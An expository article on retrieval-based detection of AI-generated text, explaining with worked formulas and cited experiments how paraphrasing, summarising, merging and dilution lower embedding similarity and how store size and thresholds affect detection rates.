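# How embedding similarity degrades when people retell AI-generated text

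## How a text is matched against stored model outputs

Stored-output search checks whether a text came from a particular language model. The company that runs the model keeps a copy of everything the model writes. When someone submits a text, such as a student essay or a news article, the company searches its copies for one that closely resembles it. A close enough resemblance counts as evidence that the text derives from that output, even if somebody has changed the wording.

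Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They had found that text reworded by a second language model got past existing detectors, most of which look for statistical traces in word choice. Rewording disturbs those traces but keeps most of the meaning, so the method compares meaning instead. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) classes the method with watermarking, in which the model hides a statistical pattern in its text as it writes. Both work only if the provider has prepared for them before the text goes out.

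Researchers have mostly tested the search on machine paraphrases. Much less is clear about what happens when a person does the rewording, and no published experiment appears to have run human retellings of AI text against a large store of outputs. The evidence has to come from neighbouring work on paraphrase, memory and search. A retelling here is any new version of a text that a person produces, and it can take several forms:

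- a paraphrase, which the person writes with the text in view;
- a summary, which keeps the main points and drops the rest;
- a merger, which combines the text with other sources;
- a version from memory, which the person writes after putting the text away;
- a version in another language.

### The search step by step

Each time a model answers a user's prompt, the provider passes the answer through a second, smaller model that turns it into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers train the embedding model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The provider stores each embedding, so after N prompts the store holds N embeddings.

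A candidate text goes through the same embedding model. The provider then compares its embedding with every one in the store and keeps the highest similarity. In the notation of Krishna and colleagues:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

Here **y**′ is the embedding of the candidate and **y**ᵢ is that of the i-th stored output. The fraction is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the two-number lists (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way and have a cosine of 1. For (2, 1) and (1, 2) it is 0.8, and for (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds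 or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

If the score exceeds a threshold T, the provider declares a match. An unaltered copy of a stored output scores exactly 1. Rewording generally lowers the score, so a retelling matches only if its score stays above T.

Two features of the formula matter particularly for human retellings. It uses only the single best match, so if a text draws equally on three stored outputs, the second and third don't raise its score. It also does not check that the best match is the true source, so the provider still records a detection if a retelling resembles some other output on the same subject closely enough to pass T. A detection rate is therefore not quite the same as recall, the share of true sources that the search finds.

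A large provider can store and search its outputs without much difficulty. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT output, about two billion visits at 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, would fill 5 terabytes. Comparing one text with 15 million stored outputs took them a second on a 14-core processor. At that rate, searching the whole month would take about 130 seconds. Usage has grown since, but a large provider has far more computing power than one such processor. Coverage and privacy are harder problems. A provider can search only its own outputs, and nobody has a collection of what people generate with open models on their own machines. A search service also reveals something about what other users asked for. Krishna and colleagues suggested that providers return only a yes or no, and only to trusted users such as teachers.

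As of late 2026, no provider appears to have announced such a search. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* both describe watermarks as the way to meet the EU's requirement that AI text be machine-recognisable. OpenAI's detector needs only the text and a secret key, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests direct logging as a possible technique for text, but neither requires it nor treats it as sufficient on its own. The first draft had required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

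### Setting the threshold

The provider sets T according to the false positive rate it is willing to accept, which is the share of texts with no stored source that the search wrongly matches. It collects texts that people wrote themselves, scores each one against the store, and sets T so that only that share of them scores higher. With 3,000 such texts and a rate of 1%, T is just below the 30th highest score.

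Krishna and colleagues used a 1% false positive rate throughout. Their human-written texts answered or continued the same prompts as the model's outputs. This is the right comparison because honest essays on a popular question resemble stored outputs on that question far more than random prose does. A provider that calibrated on random prose would set T too low and flag those essays. When the researchers set T on a random half of their human texts, between 0.8% and 1.2% of the other half were false positives, so the procedure is reasonably stable on text of the same kind. They thought 1% was probably too high for real use. At that rate, a university that checked a thousand honest essays would wrongly flag about ten.

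A lower T catches more texts that have been heavily reworded, but it also flags more texts the model didn't write, and this trade-off has to be measured. For a watermark, theory can relate the threshold to the false positive rate. Krishna and colleagues had no such relation for stored-output search, so they concluded that the provider must estimate T for its own store, its embedding model and the kind of text people submit. The estimate also goes out of date as the store grows, because a larger store offers more chances of an accidental resemblance.

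Some false positives would occur whatever the value of T. Language models can recite parts of their training data word for word, such as the Gettysburg Address. Once a model has recited that speech, the store contains it, and anyone who quotes it scores 1. Krishna and colleagues suggested searching the training data as well, and treating a text found in both places as recitation.

### Matching by words instead of embeddings

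The same search can run without embeddings. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores the words that two texts share. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, describe the assumption behind it and its relatives as a "bag of words": the text counts as an unordered collection of terms. In its usual form, the score of a stored output d for a candidate text q is

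$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w \in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\overline{|d|}}\right)}$$

where f(w, d) is the number of times the word w occurs in d, and |d| is the length of d, which the formula divides by the average length in the store. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few stored outputs contain and small for common ones. The constant k₁ controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much a long document loses for its length.

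These totals have no upper limit and tend to rise with the candidate's length, so a fixed threshold would make little sense for them. Krishna and colleagues used BM25 only to pick the best stored output. They then scored the word overlap between that output and the candidate from 0 to 1, using the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that occur in the output and the share of the output's words that occur in the candidate. T applies to this second score.

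BM25 and embedding search should fail on different retellings. "The physician prescribed rest" and "her doctor told her to stay in bed" have no word in common, so BM25 gives the pair a score of zero, while a good embedding model would place them fairly close together. But a person who rewrites every sentence about the eruption of Krakatoa will probably still write "Krakatoa", and BM25 weights that word heavily because few stored outputs contain it. The simplest embedding models resemble BM25 in ignoring word order. P-SP, the model used in the first tests of stored-output search, averages the embeddings of the pieces of a text, and their order doesn't affect the average. In those tests, which used machine paraphrases, BM25 did better than P-SP.

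### What a similarity score is worth

Whether a cosine near 0 means that two texts are unrelated, as the geometry suggests, depends on the embedding model. A raw score means little until someone has measured the scores that related and unrelated texts get on that model.

Krishna and colleagues took both reference points for P-SP from a collection of foreign novels, each with multiple English translations aligned by paragraph. Two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, while two random paragraphs from the same book, which share characters, setting and style but not content, averaged 0.09. The researchers then considered a paraphrase to have roughly kept its meaning if it scored above 0.76.

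That figure comes from human translators, so it is the more useful of the two for human retellings, but it describes an unusually faithful kind of rewording. Each translator worked from a third text, not from the other's translation, and had to translate all of it, sentence by sentence, with the text open in front of them. People who summarize a text or retell it from memory don't work under those conditions, so there is no reason to expect their versions to reach 0.76.

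Unrelated texts score much higher on text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, than on P-SP. Huang and colleagues instructed a language model to reword the documents in eight collections, from forum answers to scientific papers, while keeping the meaning and approximate length. The average cosine similarity between the original and reworded versions was between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the collection. Random pairs averaged between 0.68 and 0.74, which puts them about 45 degrees apart, compared with about 85 degrees for random paragraphs on P-SP.

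Two careful human translations score 0.76 on P-SP, but on ada-002 that score is well within the range for unrelated documents. Random pairs of the scientific papers averaged 0.74 on ada-002, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The halfway point between the scores for unrelated and reworded text is about 0.43 on P-SP and between about 0.82 and 0.86 on ada-002.

I would not extend the comparison beyond that, because the two models were tested on different kinds of pairs. The random pairs scored with P-SP came from one book, while those scored with ada-002 came from anywhere in a collection. The rewording tested with ada-002 was also mild, keeping on average between half and three quarters of the original words. A human paraphrase that changed more would presumably score below 0.93 on ada-002, but Huang and colleagues did not measure any human paraphrases.

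### Judging a pair and finding a source

Studies of text similarity often fail to distinguish two tasks. In the first, someone suspects a particular source and asks whether the text derives from it. This takes one comparison, and the reference scores above are enough for a sensible answer. In the second, no one has a source in mind, and the source, if it exists, is one entry among millions. To be found, it has to score higher than every other entry, including those on the same subject.

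Suppose a retelling scores 0.55 (an invented number) against its source on P-SP. Random paragraphs average 0.09, so anyone judging the pair would see that the two are related. But if the source is stored with several thousand other answers to the same essay question and one of them scores 0.56, the search returns that answer instead. Even when the source scores highest, the search misses the retelling if more than 1% of honest essays on the question score above 0.60 against something in the store, because T then has to be higher than 0.60.

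The usual measure for the second task is recall at k, the share of true sources that appear among the first k results. A source in fourth place counts towards recall at 10 but not recall at 1. Recall at 10 matters when an investigator can read ten candidates and pick out the right one, but recall at 1 matters for an automatic check that applies the formula, because it uses only the first result. Recall at k also leaves out the threshold. It describes searches in which a source is known to exist, but a provider checking a random essay does not know whether one does.

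A provider can make it easier to pick out the source of a text by searching fewer stored outputs. Krishna and colleagues proposed filtering by date, so that a teacher would search only the outputs from the weeks when students were working on an assignment. This filter excludes most of the store but keeps the model's answers to other students in the class, which are the most likely to be mistaken for the source.

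Nearly all the data on human retellings belong to the first task. When psychologists ask people to read a story and write it down again, or researchers pay people to paraphrase a paragraph, they know which source each version came from. Researchers can calculate from these data how far similarity to the source falls, but not how high the best of several million wrong candidates would score, because that depends on the store.

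## Why similarity falls: a worked model

A simple geometric model gives a rough idea of how high the wrong candidates in a large store would score against a human retelling, and suggests which kinds of retelling are hardest to match. It treats a text's embedding as the average of its parts' embeddings, each scaled to length 1. This is an idealisation, so the numbers indicate the rough size and direction of effects and are not predictions.

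*Paraphrastic Representations at Scale* (Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues, 2021) describes P-SP as a model that only averages the embeddings of word pieces, so it comes close to the idealisation. A part's weight in the average depends on how many word pieces it has and how long their embedding vectors are, so it differs somewhat from the part's share of the words. Most newer embedding models are transformers, networks that adjust each word's representation to the words around it before combining the representations, so averaging only approximates what they do.

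### Dilution

Suppose a student copies a whole stored output into a longer essay and writes the rest independently. Let a be the output's share of the essay, **s** the embedding of the output and **u** that of the student's own part. The essay's embedding is then a**s** + (1 − a)**u**. If the student's part has nothing to do with the output, **s** and **u** are at right angles. The dot product of the essay's embedding with **s** is then a, and Pythagoras gives the length of the essay's embedding, so the cosine is

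$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}}$$

The similarity is 0.95 when the output makes up three quarters of the essay, 0.71 at half, 0.32 at a quarter and 0.11 at a tenth. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) used shares of a quarter and a tenth when pasting model text into human documents. At a tenth, the similarity is about the same as the P-SP score for two random paragraphs from one novel, even though the student copied the output word for word.

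Usually the student's own part is on the same subject. Suppose it has a cosine of r = 0.3 with the copied output, and every other stored output on the subject has a cosine of 0.3 with both. The numerator becomes a + (1 − a)r, and 2a(1 − a)r is added to the sum under the square root. With a quarter copied, the essay scores 0.55 against its source instead of 0.32. But it also scores 0.35 against outputs the student never saw. The source's lead over them is only 0.20, compared with 0.32 when the student's part is unrelated, so the higher score is less informative about which output was copied.

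### Merging several sources

A person who writes a text from k sources in equal parts dilutes all of them. If every two sources have a cosine of r, the average of their embeddings has a squared length of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Its dot product with each source is the same number, so the cosine to each source is the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

With three unrelated sources, the similarity is 0.58, and with ten it is 0.32. If r is 0.3, the figures rise to 0.73 and 0.61, but an output on the same subject that the writer did not use scores 0.41 against the three-source text and 0.49 against the ten-source text. A true source's lead over the unused output therefore falls from 0.32 to 0.12 as the number of sources grows from three to ten.

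*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent formula for parts that are not all equally similar, where r is their average similarity and the result is the average cosine. The paper also reports a test on a transformer, bge-large. The researchers joined ten consecutive, scattered or random sentences from scientific abstracts and compared the joined text's embedding with those of the separate sentences. The more the sentences differed from each other, the further the joined text's embedding was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This shows that the effect exists in a real embedding model, though a rank correlation does not confirm the formula's exact values.

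In a second experiment, they lengthened the entries in a collection and then searched it for single sentences. When they repeated each stored sentence up to ten times, the search almost always returned the same nearest entry as before. When they instead joined each sentence to its neighbours or to random sentences, it did so about 70% of the time or less. The mixed content caused this drop, since length alone had very little effect.

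### Omission

Someone who summarises a text drops details and keeps the subject. To see the effect, split the embedding of each stored output into a topic part, which all outputs on the subject share, and a detail part at right angles to it, which belongs to that output alone. If two outputs on the subject have a cosine of q, the topic part has length √q and the detail part √(1 − q). A retelling that keeps the topic and a fraction f of the detail then has these cosines to its source and to any other output on the subject:

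$$\text{source: }\frac{q+f(1-q)}{\sqrt{q+f^2(1-q)}}\qquad\text{other: }\frac{q}{\sqrt{q+f^2(1-q)}}$$

A reasonable value for q is 0.7. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 when answers to the same prompt express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Detail kept | Cosine to the source | Cosine to other outputs on the subject | Lead of the source |
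|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

Omission hardly lowers a retelling's similarity to its source, but it raises the retelling's similarity to everything else on the subject, until many outputs are as close to it as the source is. A researcher who compared only the retelling and its source would see 0.84 and might conclude that the retelling could still be matched to its source. But an honest essay that stuck to generalities would also score 0.84, so the provider would have to set its threshold above that.

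The summary's shorter length should matter less. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested 4,410 examples for a link between a text's relative length and the individual numbers in its embedding. It found none strong enough to change the cosine similarity between texts of similar meaning by much.

### The size of the store

We can also use the model to calculate how the chance of an accidental match grows with the size of the store. Suppose an innocent text has probability p of passing the similarity threshold with each of N stored outputs, independently. The probability that it matches none of them is (1 − p)^N. For a false positive rate of 1%, this must equal 0.99, so p is about 0.01/N. Chen and Wang (2026) derive the same relation in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* for assistants that search past messages for something worth bringing up.

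Turning p into a threshold requires a distribution of scores. Suppose that scores between unrelated texts are normally distributed, with P-SP's mean of 0.09 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, and that scores for retellings have the same standard deviation around their own mean. Krishna and colleagues used stores of 3,000 to 15 million outputs; a trillion is a guess at how many a large provider would store.

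| Stored outputs | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Threshold, as a cosine | Share found if retellings average 0.76 | Share found if they average 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 thousand | 4.5 | 0.54 | 99% | 54% |
| 15 million | 6.1 | 0.70 | 73% | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 7.7 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, a provider searching a small store could find nearly all retellings that are as close as two human translations (similarity 0.76), but it would miss most of them in a very large store. It would already miss most looser retellings in a store of 15 million.

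The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed deviation. If it were 0.05, the three thresholds would be 0.32, 0.39 and 0.47, and a faithful paraphrase would exceed even the last, for a trillion outputs. If it were 0.15, the last threshold would be 1.24, which is unreachable because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

Chen and Wang measured the effect on real embeddings, though at a much smaller scale and with questions as the search texts. A cosine threshold that gave 5% false alarms with 8 stored messages gave 87% with 2,048. When they reset the threshold for each store size to hold false alarms near 5%, the share of relevant messages found fell from 71% to 8% as the store grew. The right message still ranked first in 44% of the largest stores, so many correct results ranked first but fell below the threshold. A question resembles its answer less than a paraphrase resembles its source, so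 stored-output search should decline more slowly. Extrapolating from small stores is probably still unreliable, though, because a trend fitted to Chen and Wang's results for 32 to 128 messages predicted 14% at 2,048, well above the actual 8%.

Chen and Wang proved that comparing the best score with a threshold is the best decision rule when scores are normal with equal spread. Even this rule works only if true matches score about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above unrelated texts, where N is the number of outputs. That is 5.7 for 15 million outputs and 7.4 for a trillion. To do better, a provider needs a comparison that separates true matches from false ones more sharply, for example by having a language model read the leading candidates.

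### Scores are neither normal nor independent

Real scores include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. In Chen and Wang's data, the highest embedding score for an irrelevant message exceeded 2.9 standardised units 5% of the time with 8 messages, and 5.7 units 5% of the time with 2,048. Independent normal scores would have given about 2.5 and 4.1. For word-matching scores, the level exceeded 5% of the time rose from 2.4 to 9.7. If long texts behave the same way, the thresholds in the table are too low, and a threshold on word overlap would have to rise even faster as the store grows.

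Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, found a similar gap between theory and practice. They added strings of random letters to a collection of passages, then searched it for the passages that answered real questions. With 100,000 strings, a random one outranked the correct passage for 2.1% of questions, and with 100 million it did so for 7.0%. These rates, from their best-trained 768-dimension model, are far higher than evenly spread embeddings would produce. With BM25, a random string never outranked the correct passage, because random strings share no words with a question.

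The independence assumption fails more seriously, because language models give many people much the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected answers from 42 models to 30 prompts and to reworded versions of them. Similarity between the original answers and the answers to reworded prompts was only 0.04 lower than similarity among the original answers. Near-duplicates give a completely unrelated text fewer separate chances to match, but when the candidate is an essay on a popular question, they put many stored outputs close to it.

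In an invented case, honest essays on a question have an average similarity of 0.45 to the model's answers to it, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. A thousand such answers raise the threshold for those essays to 0.88, slightly higher than a trillion unrelated outputs do. The number of outputs on the same subject may therefore matter more than the total number stored. In Chen and Wang's data, annotators judged 45% of the false alarms they labelled from stores of 64 messages to be on the right topic but useless, compared with 53% to 67% of those from larger stores.

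The average score of unrelated texts also depends on their length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With the embedding model BGE, the average cosine between different comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. Averaging would produce such a rise because it cancels what is particular to each part and leaves what all texts share. But with another model, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.13 and 0.15, so plain averaging does not describe every transformer. With a model like BGE, a provider that set its threshold on short texts would flag too many long ones.

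A high average similarity is not a problem in itself. If all embeddings share a common direction to the same degree, every cosine rises but the order of the results stays the same. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) proves this for an idealised case. Gao and colleagues point out that three embedding models with very different average similarities perform about equally well in practice. The provider needs a gap between the true source and its rivals that is large compared with the spread of the rivals' scores.

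### How much one embedding can hold

Some work asks what a single embedding per text can represent at all, however well developers train it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that must be able to return any possible set of k documents out of n, with each of them scoring at least 2γ above all the others. They proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

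$$d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof depends on how many search texts can fit in the space. Each set of documents needs its own search text, and any two of these must be at least 2γ apart, so a space with few dimensions can't fit them all.

This limit is harmless for a retelling of one source. With k = 1, a trillion outputs and a required gap of 0.2, the formula gives only 12 dimensions, and embeddings have hundreds. For a merger of ten sources it gives 109. These figures are minimums, and embeddings need more dimensions in practice. Weller and colleagues optimized embeddings directly, without making them represent text, and found that 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions before a search could return every pair, whereas the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 768 dimensions would be enough for every pair among about 1.7 million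 documents.

They then wrote a simple test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the correct answers in their first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. Each description lists many unrelated things, so the question matches only a small part of it, much as in dilution. When the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms in a version with 46 descriptions, BM25's score fell by 89%, while the score of Qwen3, one of the embedding models, fell by 39%. People who retell a text also replace words, so BM25's success on the original test may not carry over to retellings.

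In both studies of this kind, systems that keep several embeddings per text did better than those that keep one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap in what the two can rank is exponential. On the paper's benchmark, further training improved single-embedding models only marginally but multi-embedding models substantially. Both studies' benchmarks consist of cases designed to be hard, and neither contains retellings.

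### Cutting texts into sentences

A provider can apply the same idea by embedding each sentence separately and comparing individual sentences. This largely undoes dilution, because a copied sentence scores 1 against its original whether it makes up half of the essay or a hundredth. A text merged from three sources can also match all three, as long as the writer didn't blend sentences from different sources together.

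Matching individual sentences requires more comparisons. If the candidate and each stored output have 20 sentences, there are 400 times as many chances of an accidental match. With 15 million outputs and the earlier assumptions, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The higher threshold is worth accepting for a passage whose similarity had fallen to 0.32 or 0.11 through dilution. In reality the threshold would probably rise further because, as Krishna and colleagues noted, short texts are more prone to spurious matches. The provider could compensate by requiring several sentences to match the same output.

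Splitting the texts into sentences does not help with omission. If the person left out a detail, no sentence of the retelling contains it, so no finer comparison can find it. The remaining text may be a sentence such as "the eruption killed thousands of people", which will match stored sentences from many outputs about volcanoes.

Cutting can even lower the scores of summaries. A sentence that condenses five source sentences is a merger of five parts. By the merging formula, its cosine to each source sentence is 0.66 if the five have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, and 0.45 if they are unrelated. The same sentence could score much higher against the whole passage.

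## Tests with machine paraphrase

Stored-output search has a good reputation mainly because of experiments that Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. They tested it on language models that are now far out of date and used another model to do all the rewording. Nobody seems to have measured the method in as much detail since. Their results show which effects in the worked model matter in practice.

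### How the experiments worked

Three language models (GPT2-XL, OPT-13B and a version of GPT-3.5) each wrote 300-token answers to 3,000 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers also took the longest human answer to each question and set the threshold so that 1% of these human answers counted as matches. In a second task, the models continued two-sentence excerpts from Wikipedia, and the next 300 tokens of the real article served as the human text.

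To reword the outputs, the researchers used the collection of novels with multiple English translations to train DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model, to turn one translator's version of a passage into another's. One setting controls how many words DIPPER changes, and another controls how much it reorders the text. Both run from 0 to 100, and a word setting of 20 changes roughly a fifth of the words. In the hardest test, both settings were 60. DIPPER reworded each output once, three sentences at a time. The researchers then cut the original, the paraphrase and the human text to the same number of words.

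The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's reworded answers that each method detected. "Heavy" means a word setting of 60 with no reordering.

| Stored outputs | P-SP, heavy | P-SP, heavy and reordered | BM25, heavy | BM25, heavy and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers from GPT2-XL | 95.6% | 87.7% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| 9,000 answers from all three models | 88.9% | 75.4% | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| 3,000 answers from GPT2-XL and 43,000 other chatbot responses | 94.0% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

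Both methods detected 100% of the unaltered answers. Other detectors did much worse on reworded text. After the heaviest rewording, a watermark detector found 55.8% of GPT2-XL's answers, and DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of a model, found 7.6%.

BM25 did better than P-SP on all three stores, so even the heaviest rewording evidently left enough rare words to match on. Reordering caused a further loss even though neither method uses word order, so DIPPER must have changed or lost more of the content when it also rearranged the text.

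### Rival answers and the threshold

The number of answers to the same question mattered more than the size of the store. Adding 43,000 miscellaneous chatbot responses lowered P-SP's rate on the hardest test by only 2.9 points. Adding the 6,000 answers that the other two models had given to the same questions lowered it by 12.3 points.

Even for the smallest store, the threshold must have been above 0.76, because 96.2% of GPT2-XL's most heavily reworded answers scored above 0.76 against their source but only 87.7% passed the threshold. The worked model gave a threshold of 0.54 for a store of 3,000 unrelated outputs. The actual threshold was probably higher because the human texts answered the same questions as the stored outputs.

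This problem may be worse for better models. GPT-3.5's reworded answers were detected almost as often in the pooled store (84.6%) as in a store of its own answers (85.1%), while the rates for the two weaker models fell by about 9 and 12 points. Roughly the same threshold applied to all three models' answers in the pooled store. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to the human ones, so they largely determined that threshold.

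The Wikipedia task gave much lower detection rates, which people rarely quote. With only GPT-3.5's 3,000 outputs in the store, P-SP detected 49.5% of the most heavily reworded texts and BM25 detected 37.4%, compared with 81.5% and 98.0% for GPT2-XL. BM25's rate stayed at 37.4% when the other models' outputs were added to the store, which again suggests that the similarity of GPT-3.5's outputs to human text determined the threshold. GPT-3.5 may have learned many of the articles, or at least how such articles usually continue, so that its versions overlapped with the real ones.

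Current models hold far more knowledge than GPT-3.5 did. For factual subjects, where the number of things to say is limited, the GPT-3.5 result on Wikipedia may therefore be a better guide to current models than the GPT2-XL results in the table.

### Fifteen million stored outputs

The best-known figures for stored-output search, 97.3% and 80.4%, are BM25 results from a larger experiment in the same paper. P-SP did worse at every store size, so citing these figures in support of embedding search overstates its performance.

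Krishna and colleagues used two existing collections of 15 million outputs each, one from a model trained to write like Project Gutenberg books and the other from a model trained to write like Wikipedia. They reworded 2,000 outputs and searched for them in stores of different sizes. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-like text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-like text. Encyclopaedia articles share more names and stock phrases than passages from different books do, which may explain the difference.

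A loss of 9.6 points for a fifteenfold increase matters because the real store would be so much larger. If each further fifteenfold increase lowered the rate by the same amount, the rate for Wikipedia-like text would be about 63% at two billion outputs, roughly the number in the paper's storage estimate for a month of ChatGPT use. This is only a straight-line extrapolation, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Krishna and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that two long texts are very unlikely to match by accident and that better search methods than BM25 exist. The first argument is weaker when both texts answer the same question.

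The researchers estimated that generating a billion ChatGPT responses would cost about $1 million at 2023 prices, so they expected that only a provider with its own database could test this at full scale.

Short texts are much harder to detect. The researchers cut the reworded texts to various lengths and used BM25 to search for them in a store of 2 million outputs. At 20 tokens, about one sentence, the search detected less than 25% of them. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. A one-sentence retelling is therefore probably too short for this kind of search to detect reliably, even if it is faithful.

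### Repeated rewording

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues found in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that stored-output search still detected almost all outputs after one machine rewording, but fewer than about 60% after five. In their survey, Ghosal and colleagues cite the same work for a drop of 75%. They also raise the question of whether the search failed to recognise the meaning or the rewording had removed it. If the meaning was gone, the missed detections would hardly be a fault in the search.

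Lost meaning probably explains only part of the drop. Human raters gave one of the top two marks for preserving content to 70% of the texts from the first round and 61% of those from the fifth. But when Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the passages, it was right 97% of the time with the originals and 95.5% of the time after five rounds of rewording, so most of the facts seem to have survived. The comparison is indirect, because the raters and the question-answering model saw different passages from those in the detection test.

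### Newer embedding models and paraphrasers

P-SP is a simple model, and newer ones might cope better with rewording. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested five of them on standard benchmarks after a language model, Gemma 3, had reworded the texts. The rewording was extensive, and the number of word edits needed to turn a sentence into its paraphrase averaged 81% of the longer version's length. Four language models rated how well the paraphrases preserved the meaning, and their average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5.

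Nine of the benchmarks consist of pairs of texts that people have rated for similarity. An embedding model scores higher the more closely the order of its cosine similarities matches the order of the human ratings, up to a maximum of 100. Rewording lowered the average score by 3.9 points. The model with the best original score, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell from 84.9 to 79.9. The drop was no smaller for larger models. The smallest Qwen3 version lost 4.2 points and the largest lost 5.0.

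The loss depended strongly on the benchmark. Scores fell by 10.5 points on one whose texts average 11 words, but rose by 0.5 points on one whose texts average 461 words. Frank and Afli suggest that each word matters more in a short text. The averaging model from the previous section also predicts a smaller loss for long texts, because the small shifts from many replaced words partly cancel out. This is encouraging for stored-output search, since most essays and articles are long.

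These scores do not indicate detection rates, however. A model can rank pairs in the same order even if all its cosine similarities fall, and the benchmark pairs involve no threshold or store of outputs. The study's closest test to stored-output search was a single English search benchmark, on which the average score fell by 1.3 points.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with newer paraphrasers. PAN is a long-running series of text-analysis competitions. The organisers used versions of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral to reword paragraphs from one scientific article and insert them into another. Competing programs then had to match each reworded paragraph to its original. The best program, which used the embedding model Linq, found about 82% of the reworded text, while a word-matching program from 2012 found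 5% to 8%.

This is consistent with BM25's success against DIPPER, because BM25 matches individual words, while the 2012 program looks for sequences of words that occur in both texts. A paraphraser breaks up such sequences even when it keeps many of the individual words.

Only about half of the text Linq flagged came from reworded paragraphs, even though it compared just two articles at a time. A search of millions of outputs would need a much stricter threshold.

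### Combining the search with other methods

A provider does not have to rely on similarity alone. He, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *SEFD*, combined it with a second detector that judges the text without a store. Let s be the highest cosine similarity to a stored output and d the other detector's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the constants they used, the combined score is

$$\frac{d}{(1.1-s)^{1/6}}$$

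An exact match (s = 1) multiplies the other detector's score, d, by 1.47, while a similarity of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.09. The similarity adjusts the other score but cannot replace it. For example, an exact copy of a stored output with d = 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.29, while a human text with d = 0.4 and a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.44, so the human text looks more like AI text than the copy does.

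He and colleagues again used Reddit questions and DIPPER, but with four language models, including GPT-4o mini. One of their detectors measures how probable a text is under a language model. By itself, at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 10.8% of GPT-4o mini's reworded answers. Adding a store that initially held a fifth of the original answers raised this to 30.0%. Combining the store with a watermark detector worked better, raising that detector's rate for reworded GPT2-XL answers from 61.7% to 85.0%.

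With the watermark, a store that started empty did better still, at 90.7%. The system adds suspicious texts to the store as they arrive, so it soon fills up. He and colleagues attribute such results to their small embedding model, which sometimes wrongly matched a human answer to a stored one because both used the question's vocabulary, another instance of the problem of rival answers.

The system also has a rule for texts that someone rewords repeatedly. If a new text is very similar to a stored one but the other detector does not flag it, the new text replaces the stored one, so the next version has a closer match. Over three rounds of rewording, detection declined less steeply than with DetectGPT alone, where it fell almost to zero. The risk is that an honest text on the same subject could also replace a stored output, and later honest texts would then match it.

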